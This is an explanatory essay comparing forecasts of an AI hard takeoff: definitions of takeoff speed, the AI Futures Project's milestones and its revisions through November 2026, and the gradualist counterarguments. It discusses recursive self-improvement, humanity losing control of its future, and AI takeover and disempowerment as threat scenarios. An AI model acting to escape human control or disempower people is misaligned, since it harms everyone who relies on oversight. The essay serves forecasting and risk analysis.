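# Hard takeoff within a decade: how likely it is, and how such forecasts compare with estimates of extinction risk

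## What a hard takeoff is and what is being forecast

A hard takeoff is a rise of artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human ability to far beyond it, so fast that society has little time to respond. A soft takeoff covers the same distance over years or decades, with intermediate stages that people can see and react to. People usually ask whether there is a real chance of a hard takeoff in the next eight to ten years, or whether the idea is too strange to take seriously.

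Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) gathered statements from prominent AI safety researchers who think very rapid progress could be a year or less away. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project and expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. The article also reports sceptics' arguments that recent gains came with huge infusions of money and computing power that may not continue, and that AI that gets better at AI research may still not set off runaway progress. The two camps disagree on substance, but they also use the same terms to mean different things, which makes it hard to tell how far apart they are until those terms are defined.

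### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The argument from there is short:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So the ultraintelligent machine is better than people at designing machines.
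3. So it can design machines better than any that people could design, itself included.
4. Those machines are better designers again, and the process repeats, leaving human intelligence far behind.

Good only implied that the last step repeats. Ord (2026) makes this explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where a first AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is more capable than the last at AI research and everything else. This process is now called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, including for cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which ability escalates rapidly.

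Good's premises could all be true without leading to an explosion, because they don't specify how much better each machine is than the last. If each improvement is smaller than the one before, ability can level off even though every generation beats its predecessor. The argument also doesn't specify how long each cycle of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time, so it leaves open how fast an explosion would be. Ten cycles would take five years at six months each but ten weeks at one week each, and Good's reasoning is consistent with both.

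Good also assumed more than he needed to. A machine that beats people at everything could certainly design AI, but a machine that beats them only at AI research might be able to as well. Present-day forecasters watch AI research closely because they expect the loop to start there, possibly well before any machine meets Good's definition.

Good thought that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and nothing in his argument implies disaster. The worry comes from a condition he attached, which the forecasting newsletter Telling the Future quotes: such a machine would be the last invention people need to make, so long as it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

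### How fast counts as fast

The best-known scale of takeoff speed comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to AI Impacts, a research group, a fast takeoff on this scale lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A takeoff of several weeks falls between the fast and moderate bands. AI Impacts adds that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. People disagree about which criteria to use.

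Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on economic growth, which avoids the need to measure intelligence. A takeoff is slow if the world economy completes a doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* points out that, on this approach, a fast takeoff is any takeoff that is not slow.

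An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So even Christiano's "slow" takeoff involves far faster growth than the world economy has ever had. Someone who predicts a slow takeoff is still predicting an upheaval, with some warning before the most extreme part.

The two definitions can classify the same events differently. Suppose AI goes from human level to far beyond it over three years, mostly inside a few companies, while the rest of the economy adopts it slowly and keeps growing at ordinary rates. Output then doubles in a year. This takeoff would be moderate on Bostrom's scale but fast by Christiano's test, because no four-year doubling came before the one-year doubling.

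"Slow" is also a confusing term because it suggests that a takeoff will be both gradual and late, which are two separate things. Christiano uses it to mean smooth. A smooth takeoff can finish at an earlier date than an abrupt one, because useful AI systems that arrive early can help develop the next ones. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* discusses this confusion and suggests, with weak confidence, that the smooth takeoff would usually finish first.

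Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, prefers a third measure, the speed of progress in physical technology. In an essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Cotra then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year.

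On the fast view, AI that automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, then takes months, weeks or even days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI also speeds up its own improvement, but this feedback loop requires automating the whole physical chain of production behind AI as well. That takes longer and people would see signs of it along the way, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks hold neither view and expect no takeoff at all, with AI only making research modestly faster or keeping it from slowing down.

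### The milestones

A forecast of takeoff speed needs a defined start and end. The traditional start is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost everything people can, but it is a poor choice. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, show how much the wording matters. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between descriptions that may sound nearly equivalent. Definitions are only part of the problem. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

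Defining the start of takeoff loosely also distorts estimates of its speed. Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder version of it in mind. Their takeoff then looks longer because they measure it from an earlier point.

The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the first, the Automated Coder, as an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the next, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Both definitions describe a hypothetical choice,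 so a company could reach either milestone without dismissing anyone.

The two differ mostly in what AI researchers call research taste, which is skill at setting directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An AI that writes flawless code but chooses experiments badly is only an Automated Coder.

The remaining milestones concern general ability. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland and colleagues equate it with AI that can automate all white-collar work. Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines "much better" with a somewhat arbitrary threshold, which requires the gap between the AI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

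In December 2025 Eli Lifland, the model's co-author, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after the Automated Coder, and a 60% chance that it would arrive less than three years after. The model's simulations ranged from a takeoff lasting months, counted from the Superhuman AI Researcher, to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more computing power is available.

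All of those durations except a decades-long fizzle are moderate on Bostrom's scale, and so are those in much of the current discussion of an intelligence explosion. In Cotra's fast view, the AI itself improves over months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes decades of scientific and technological progress compressed into years or months. Readers who know the older meaning of "hard takeoff", in which a machine takes over the world within days, can easily mistake these for forecasts of that. Any takeoff that lasts days also lasts less than a year, so Lifland's probability for the strict kind cannot be higher than 30%. It could be much lower, but we can't tell from the published figure.

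In looser current use, "hard takeoff" can mean any takeoff that lasts up to about a year. There is a fair case for this broader use, because speed is dangerous when decisions can't keep up with events, and that can happen at speeds well below the strict standard. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this by imagining the last century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

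### Three events, three probabilities

Even a precise forecast of takeoff speed covers only part of what people fear. Muehlhauser (2012) divided the subject into three claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that an intelligence explosion would then probably produce vastly superhuman AI, and that such an explosion could destroy everything people value if uncontrolled, or benefit humanity enormously if controlled. Evidence for one of these claims need not be evidence for the next. For example, a new record on a programming test may bring the expected arrival of human-level AI closer without much changing the estimated chance of a fast takeoff or a catastrophe.

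The probabilities that people assign to these events are credences, which express how strongly someone believes something. They are not observed frequencies, and takeoffs have none to observe. A 10% credence in a hard takeoff means being about as confident of it as of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten.

According to Gizmodo, Good did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability, because someone who starts from complete disbelief can never learn otherwise. The same reasoning applies to a hard takeoff. Someone who calls it "too strange to count" is either giving it a probability of exactly zero, which commits them to ignoring all future evidence, or giving it a very small probability, in which case they should say roughly how small.

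Lifland's 30% is a conditional probability, which is the probability of one event given that another occurs. It is the chance of a takeoff in under a year if an Automated Coder exists, and it does not indicate when, or whether, one will exist. Someone who accepted the 30% and thought an Automated Coder 70% likely within ten years would multiply the two, giving a 21% chance that one arrives in that time and sets off such a takeoff. Conditions are also easy to miss when they appear in a subordinate clause. When Lifland and colleagues forecast in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, they assume that nobody deliberately slows development down by much.

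Suppose Anna and Ben both give human-level AI an 80% chance of arriving within ten years. Anna thinks that if it arrives, the chance of a takeoff in under a year is only 10%, so she gives the two together an 8% chance. Ben puts the chance of such a takeoff at 75%, so he gives the two together a 60% chance. But he thinks people would probably keep control, and gives catastrophe only a 2% chance even after a fast takeoff, so his chance of all three is 1.2%. If a journalist asked them only whether human-level AI is coming soon, they would seem to agree, even though their forecasts of a fast takeoff are very different.

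Some real people resemble Anna and others resemble Ben. Cotra describes a large group like Anna, who expect AGI in a few years and then a very slow transformation of the world. *Telling the Future* is closer to Ben on the last step. It predicts that humans will soon no longer be the most capable actors in the world, but takes no position on whether a singularity is near. It also rejects the estimate of Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade.

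Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives only the risk of catastrophe from a hard takeoff. A soft takeoff could also cause a catastrophe, and so could misuse of AI that never gets much beyond human level. Ben's total probability of AI catastrophe might therefore be well above 1.2%.

### Extinction, catastrophe and disempowerment

The third event also needs a careful definition, because "catastrophe" covers very different outcomes. Extinction means that everyone dies. Forecasting panels generally define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people today. Every extinction is a catastrophe in this sense, so a forecaster's probability of catastrophe should be at least as high as their probability of extinction over the same period.

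Disempowerment is permanent if humanity can never regain the ability to decide its own future. People might live on, even comfortably, under systems they can no longer overrule. If nobody died in the process, a panel that measures catastrophe by deaths would not count this as one, although many people who worry about AI would consider it among the worst possible outcomes.

Public warnings often blur the difference between losing control and extinction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi reproduces an exchange from November 2026 in which Lifland wrote of being very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. A reader asked what losing control meant in practice. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that the phrase was confusing, since some people use it as a euphemism for total human extinction and others for something as mild as gradual disempowerment.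 Zvi separately lists several events that one might be timing, including the point of no return (after which human decisions no longer change how events play out), a visible takeover by AI, and the death of every person. Years could pass between the point of no return and extinction, and extinction might never happen.

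## The case that takeoff will come within a few years

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has published one of the most detailed arguments for an early takeoff. It starts with the work of AI research, which is mostly writing code, deciding which experiments to run, and running them on expensive chips. AI systems are improving fast at coding, and AI companies already rely on them for it. Once AI can do all the coding, research speeds up, and AI sooner becomes better than people at choosing experiments too. From then on, no part of the work has to wait for a person, and every improvement in the AI speeds up the search for the next one.

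Kokotajlo accepts that present systems may lack something important, and in December 2025 he named two gaps he found plausible: learning continually on the job, and learning from as few examples as people need. But he doubted that AI research has to wait for either. A company can pool what thousands of deployed copies learn and retrain its models often, which might make up for much of the difference. If that is enough to automate research, the automated researchers can look for the missing methods themselves. Kokotajlo also pointed to the past decade, in which, as the AI Futures Project recounts, critics named one supposed limit after another and researchers got past them. That record is a good reason to doubt the next claim of a permanent limit, but it is weaker evidence about how many years the next limit will take to overcome.

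### Coding, research taste and the closed loop

The AI Futures Model turns this argument into a simulation with three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The model's original version relied on METR's time horizon for this stage. METR records how long skilled people need for various software tasks and finds the length of task that an AI completes with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. This length has been doubling every few months. The model extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for an AI to replace a company's programmers.

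The extended line could bend either way. Shortages of chips, money or energy could slow progress, and help from AI could speed it up. The modellers also have a theoretical reason to expect an upward bend. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite time horizon, and a steady exponential never reaches infinity. So if such an AI is ever to exist, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

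The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company with an Automated Coder has as much programming labour as it can use but hardly any more chips, so it can't run many more experiments and has to choose better ones. How long this stage lasts depends on how much automated coding helps when chips are scarce, how good the AI's research taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves. In August 2026 Lifland's central estimate was that a top human researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher.

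In the third stage AI does all the research, and the speed of takeoff depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, take about 19 months, but if each takes 1.2 times as long, they take 13 years.

The six months are only for illustration, but the two ratios come from the AI Futures Project. Its original 2025 model used a ratio of about 0.7. The December 2025 model had a median of 1.2 when improving research taste alone drove progress. In 38% of its simulations the doublings got shorter, and in 17% they shortened at least as fast as in the original model. The full simulation also includes growing supplies of chips, so progress in its slow cases is faster than in the 13-year example.

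### Measured inputs and guesses

The modellers say that only some of their inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's time horizons are measurements, and there are decent records of how much computing power AI companies have used. The modellers guessed the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs and how much the trend will bend upward. Estimates of how fast AI gains research taste rested on very little direct evidence until 2026. The modellers describe their conversion from skill at AI research to general ability as very rough.

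The later stages of the simulation therefore rest on less evidence. The first stage extrapolates a data series, but nobody has ever observed the third. Kokotajlo had little trust in the model's arrival dates, and for this reason he trusted its estimates of takeoff speed even less.

Even the forecast for the first stage is sensitive to guesses. With Kokotajlo's December inputs, replacing the upward-bending trend with a plain exponential delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Keeping the plain exponential but using the shorter doubling time of recent models moved the date back to 2030.

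The measurements have faults too. Kokotajlo noted that more skilled people tended to set the human times for METR's longer tasks, so the lengths are not strictly comparable. A more basic worry is that tasks with clear right answers are easier than ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that the systems handle much shorter tasks there. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. If those internal figures are representative, the first stage will take longer than the benchmark implies.

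### From AI 2027 to later dates and back

The group became widely known through AI 2027, a scenario it published in April 2025. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, summarizes it in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to accelerate AI research substantially, AI passes human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

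The coding milestone in that scenario was more demanding than the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* called it a superhuman coder, which had to do coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer.

Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median was 2028. A forecast's median can fall later than its most likely year when the slower possibilities are spread thinly over many decades. Lifland's median was 2031. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed, which means roughly a one in five chance that things would go at least that fast.

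The medians then moved later for most of a year, and sooner after that:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 2028 | 2031 | |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
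| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The forecast's delay in 2025 came more from corrections to the model than from news about AI. With Lifland's inputs, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The old model had wrongly assumed that software improvements never get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated the speedup from intermediate systems. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did accounting for the computing power that experiments need. The last year came from revised estimates of other inputs, partly in response to slower progress on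 METR's measure.

Lifland then added a margin for undiscovered mistakes, which moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032. The resulting range was wide, with a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085.

By April 2026, new evidence had moved the forecasts earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mainly to faster progress in agentic coding, in which an AI carries out a programming job by itself over many steps. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he relaxed his requirement for the Automated Coder, from 80% success on tasks that take a person three years to 80% on tasks that take one year. With a doubling every four months, that change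 brings the date forward by about six months.

In August, Lifland and colleagues reduced their dependence on the time horizon by adding two other ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. One is based on AI companies' revenue and the other on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They preferred uplift because it is easier to say how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than how long its time horizon would be.

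The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's three inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. In his full model, growth speeds up near the end, and the date was earlier.

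The forecast depends surprisingly little on the starting point. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as close to a lower bound for current uplift, based on a METR study of programmers. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 delays the forecast date only from May 2028 to spring 2030. Whether growth stays exponential for several more years matters far more. The main evidence on growth came from surveys in which Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at 1.25 and then, seven months later, at 4. People may well overrate how much a tool helps them, but a constant exaggeration would not create such a steep rise.

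All three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's inputs, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, since the revenue and time horizon data are separate. But the same person had guessed the threshold for every method, and the authors acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Halstead, who was forecasting with the group for the first time, thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

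### The forecast of November 2026

The largest change came after a METR study estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Using METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their three August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who makes his own forecasts, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

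Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires employees to become much more than 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips, and AI help does not supply more of those. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double in speed.

Lifland and colleagues then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

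| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their labour | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that comes with each gain in measured AI ability | July or December 2027 |
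| A simple growth model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match the 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date because the surviving simulations usually assume that AI already has good research taste, about equal to a median human researcher's by September 2026. They also include the further acceleration as AI takes over more of the work, which most of the simple extrapolations leave out. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because this implies slower growth between May and November.

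All the authors concluded that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If Top-Expert-Dominating AI has a 50% chance of meeting that date without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown large enough to delay it past 2027, the overall chance is 40%.

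The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. Most use data from a single company, and several depend on METR's estimate, though METR would not have been surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3. Filtering the simulations is also a problem, because if a model gives an event a 4% chance and a noisy measurement then indicates that it happened, the measurement could be wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that METR would report a speed-up this large 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The report should then raise the probability that the speed-up is real from 4% to only 20%. To become much more confident than that, the authors had to conclude that their old model was also mistaken. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 some weeks earlier, which was some reason to think so. But the authors could not establish what had gone wrong with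 the model, and they called their analysis highly preliminary.

Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but thought it was too large. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thought the authors should have changed their forecast months earlier, when AI companies were already describing the acceleration, and asked why they had needed METR's report to believe it.

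### How long the takeoff would last

In the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence arrives about a year after AI first greatly speeds up research. This is a hard takeoff in the looser sense but much too slow to be one in the strict sense.

The December 2025 forecasts were slower. In the model, superintelligence had a 26% chance of arriving within a year of the Automated Coder and a 43% chance of arriving within three years. Lifland's own estimates, 30% and 60%, were higher mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. So Lifland considered a hard takeoff, even in the looser sense, a serious possibility but less likely than not. Lifland's most likely single outcome, at 40%, was a takeoff of more than three years.

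The August update forecast an even slower takeoff. It added the time it takes to train a new model with each improved method, which had previously been left out, and this made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead suspected that there were other delays of this kind still to be found, and so gave a 25% chance that something would make the step from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI take at least six months.

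The November update is mostly about arrival dates, but those dates also bear on takeoff speed. Suppose one of its authors gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 70% chance of arriving before 2028 and Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 50% chance. On that forecast, if the first arrives before 2028, there is a five-in-seven chance that the second does too, probably within months of the first. Getting from there to superintelligence could still take longer.

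An early start may also make a fast takeoff more likely. In the December model, 35% of the simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027 then had doublings that shortened faster than in the original AI 2027 model. That was about twice the share among all simulations. Some inputs, such as how much AI helps with research, affect both when takeoff starts and how fast it is. Kokotajlo was not convinced, because he thought a late start could produce an extremely fast takeoff, with huge stocks of chips built up by then.

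### Other forecasters

In November 2026, Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Paul Christiano, who had earlier argued for a slow takeoff and now sits on OpenAI's board, said the same month that very rapid progress could come soon. Mother Jones quotes Cotra saying that some of the evidence, taken at face value, implies extreme superintelligence within a year. The article adds that even most people who worry about such risks expect the extreme ones to be a few years away.

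Alexander is more cautious. In April 2025 he was among the AI 2027 contributors whose medians fell in the late 2020s or early 2030s. In June 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defined AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. This median is no earlier than his 2025 one and may be later. His forecast is only partly independent, since he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's.

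Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will go from AGI to outperforming the top human geniuses in most fields within a year, and a 50% chance that it will within four. He expects adoption to be slower, with a 50% chance that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of becoming able to. On his median estimates, AI would surpass the top human geniuses while most offices were still learning to use earlier systems.

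Alexander gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034 and a 25% chance of a gap of under a year, which multiply to about 12%. Lifland's figures from December 2025, when Lifland's predicted dates were at their latest, give a similar 15%, from a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2032 and a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of it. Both calculations assume that the speed of takeoff is independent of its date. If takeoff tends to be faster when AGI arrives early, as in the AI Futures Model, both results should be somewhat higher.

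### Whether forecasts that move this much mean anything

In January 2026 newspapers reported that the AI 2027 group had pushed back its predicted date. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* described a delay of about three years and quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had called the scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo." Ten months later the group was again forecasting an intelligence explosion in 2027. Such forecasts may reflect only the latest results and the forecasters' mood.

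The rest of the field moved in much the same way. The podcast host Wiblin (2026) says expected dates came sharply closer in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then moved further away than before in the second half of the year. Greenblatt moved his forecast later because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress he had thought quite possible (Redwood Research, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). Forecasters also influence each other. Kokotajlo gave a median of the end of 2029 in August 2025, just after a conversation with Greenblatt, and Lifland attributes part of an earlier change to spending time around people who expected AGI soon. When several forecasters move together, they may be responding to one piece of evidence and to each other.

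*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) says that the group was never confident of 2027 and had emphasised its uncertainty from the start. Several newspapers had compared the group's old most likely year with its new median, which made the delay look larger than it was. The group thinks forecasters should revise their estimates in either direction when they get new evidence or find a mistake.

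Forecasters who revise their dates are not necessarily being inconsistent. A forecaster who expects the next revision to be towards an earlier date should make that change immediately, so the direction of honest revisions should be unpredictable, and some will reverse earlier ones. Changes in dates can also exaggerate changes in a forecaster's views, because when growth is exponential, a small change in the assumed rate can shift a milestone by years, as with Kokotajlo's 2034 and 2030 dates for the same inputs.

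The reply gives less reason to think the dates are informative. Lifland's December range, mid-2027 to 2085, is so wide that it could accommodate almost any later revision, and it gives little guidance to anyone deciding what to do in 2027. The large effect of modelling mistakes in 2025 is also a reason to expect that more remain.

But predicting whether takeoff will begin within ten years requires less precision than predicting whether it will begin in 2027. Although Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their forecasts since April 2025, every median they have published in that time was less than ten years away, including the latest, Lifland's January 2035 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

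As recently as July 2022, Lifland gave transformative AI only about a 20% chance by 2036, with a median around 2050. Cotra's 2020 forecast, which compared the computing power available for AI with that of the human brain, also had a median of about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of Cotra's assumptions held up well but that her conclusion was about twenty years too late.

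## The case that progress will stay gradual

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts depend on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Many critics accept that AI can do this but doubt that the result would be sudden. They give at least four independent reasons: the loop will start weakly, its gains will spread to competitors, it will run out of easy improvements, or the world outside the laboratory will respond slowly.

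### Weaker systems come first

Paul Christiano argued that a worse version of a technology usually exists before a better one. Before anyone has AI powerful enough to double the world economy in a year, then, someone would have AI that can make it grow by, say, 50% a year. He expected a gap of years between the two, rather than months or decades. During those years the weaker AI would already be speeding up research, including research on AI. The first AI able to design its successor without help would therefore change less than Good's argument suggests.

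Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest advocates of the hard takeoff view, objects that evolution once produced such a jump. Chimpanzee and human brains are biologically similar, yet only humans build technology. If a small change in design mattered so much then, it could again. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to build technology, so large, easy gains were available once selection began to favour it. AI companies have been trying to make their systems useful all along, so they should already have made gains of that kind. This is a good answer unless every company is overlooking the same thing, which might be one of Kokotajlo's two candidates for a missing ingredient, continual learning and learning from few examples.

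By Christiano's own test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Smooth progress can fail this test. A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, illustrates this with a simple model in which total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. In the four years before that, AI output grows from 1/81 to 1, so the total almost doubles. With a little growth in human output, it would fully double and the takeoff would count as slow.

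If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling of the total comes when AI output goes from 0.125 to 1.25. In the four years before that, the total grew by only about an eighth. This takeoff is fast, even though AI output followed a smooth exponential in both cases. In the same comment, the author raised their probability of a fast takeoff, by this test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%.

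Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* finds both acceleration and stalling in economic history. The doubling of world output that ended in the year 1000 took about 1,000 years, the one that ended in 1900 took about 40, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. Growth accelerated enormously over that period without any sudden jump. But the next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took even longer.

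So Christiano concedes a lot about speed. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model of this kind of gradual takeoff. In the model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and it becomes significantly superhuman within another year. That last year would be a hard takeoff in the looser sense, so a person can accept the whole argument for continuity and still expect one.

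Events up to late 2026 partly fit Christiano's picture. AI that can't yet replace a research team has already sped up research, and Lifland and colleagues estimate a factor of about 1.7 at Anthropic. But Christiano also expected weaker AI to transform the world before the strongest systems arrived, and the world economy is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year that a four-year doubling requires. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, the world will look more like the one Christiano's opponents imagined. The economic test remains open, because a four-year doubling could still come before a one-year doubling.

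### Many small advances, spread across many firms

Christiano took over the gradualist side of a 2008 dispute between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky's premise was that self-improvement past a critical point "reaches superintelligence on a timescale of weeks or less" (quoted in Luuk, 2026, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*). A single project could then leave everyone else behind before they could react.

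Hanson thought that innovation rarely works this way. Useful systems have many parts, and most progress comes from small improvements by many people. Firms copy these improvements, buy them, or hire the people who know how to make them. A project that relied only on its own discoveries would have to outpace the rest of the world combined. Hanson therefore expected the whole industry to advance together, perhaps without any single invention identifiable as the first AGI.

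Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be computer copies of human brains. His book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy of such copies that doubles about once a month, far faster than anything in Christiano's slow scenario. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about whether one project could produce such rapid growth alone.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun makes a similar argument today. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract people's reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. One step in LeCun's reasoning is that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so no one can gain a lasting, decisive lead. The paper also compares his reasoning with that of Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks people cannot permanently control superintelligence. The two men agreed about what present AI can do, but disagreed about how fast its abilities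 will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

Hanson's forecast about brain copies has failed so far. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. Today's leading systems are also large general models, which counts against his emphasis on many separate parts. But his expectation about competition has held, since several companies are near the frontier and none is far ahead of the rest. Progress has also taken huge amounts of money and computing power, so a lone inventor looks less likely to pull far ahead than in 2008.

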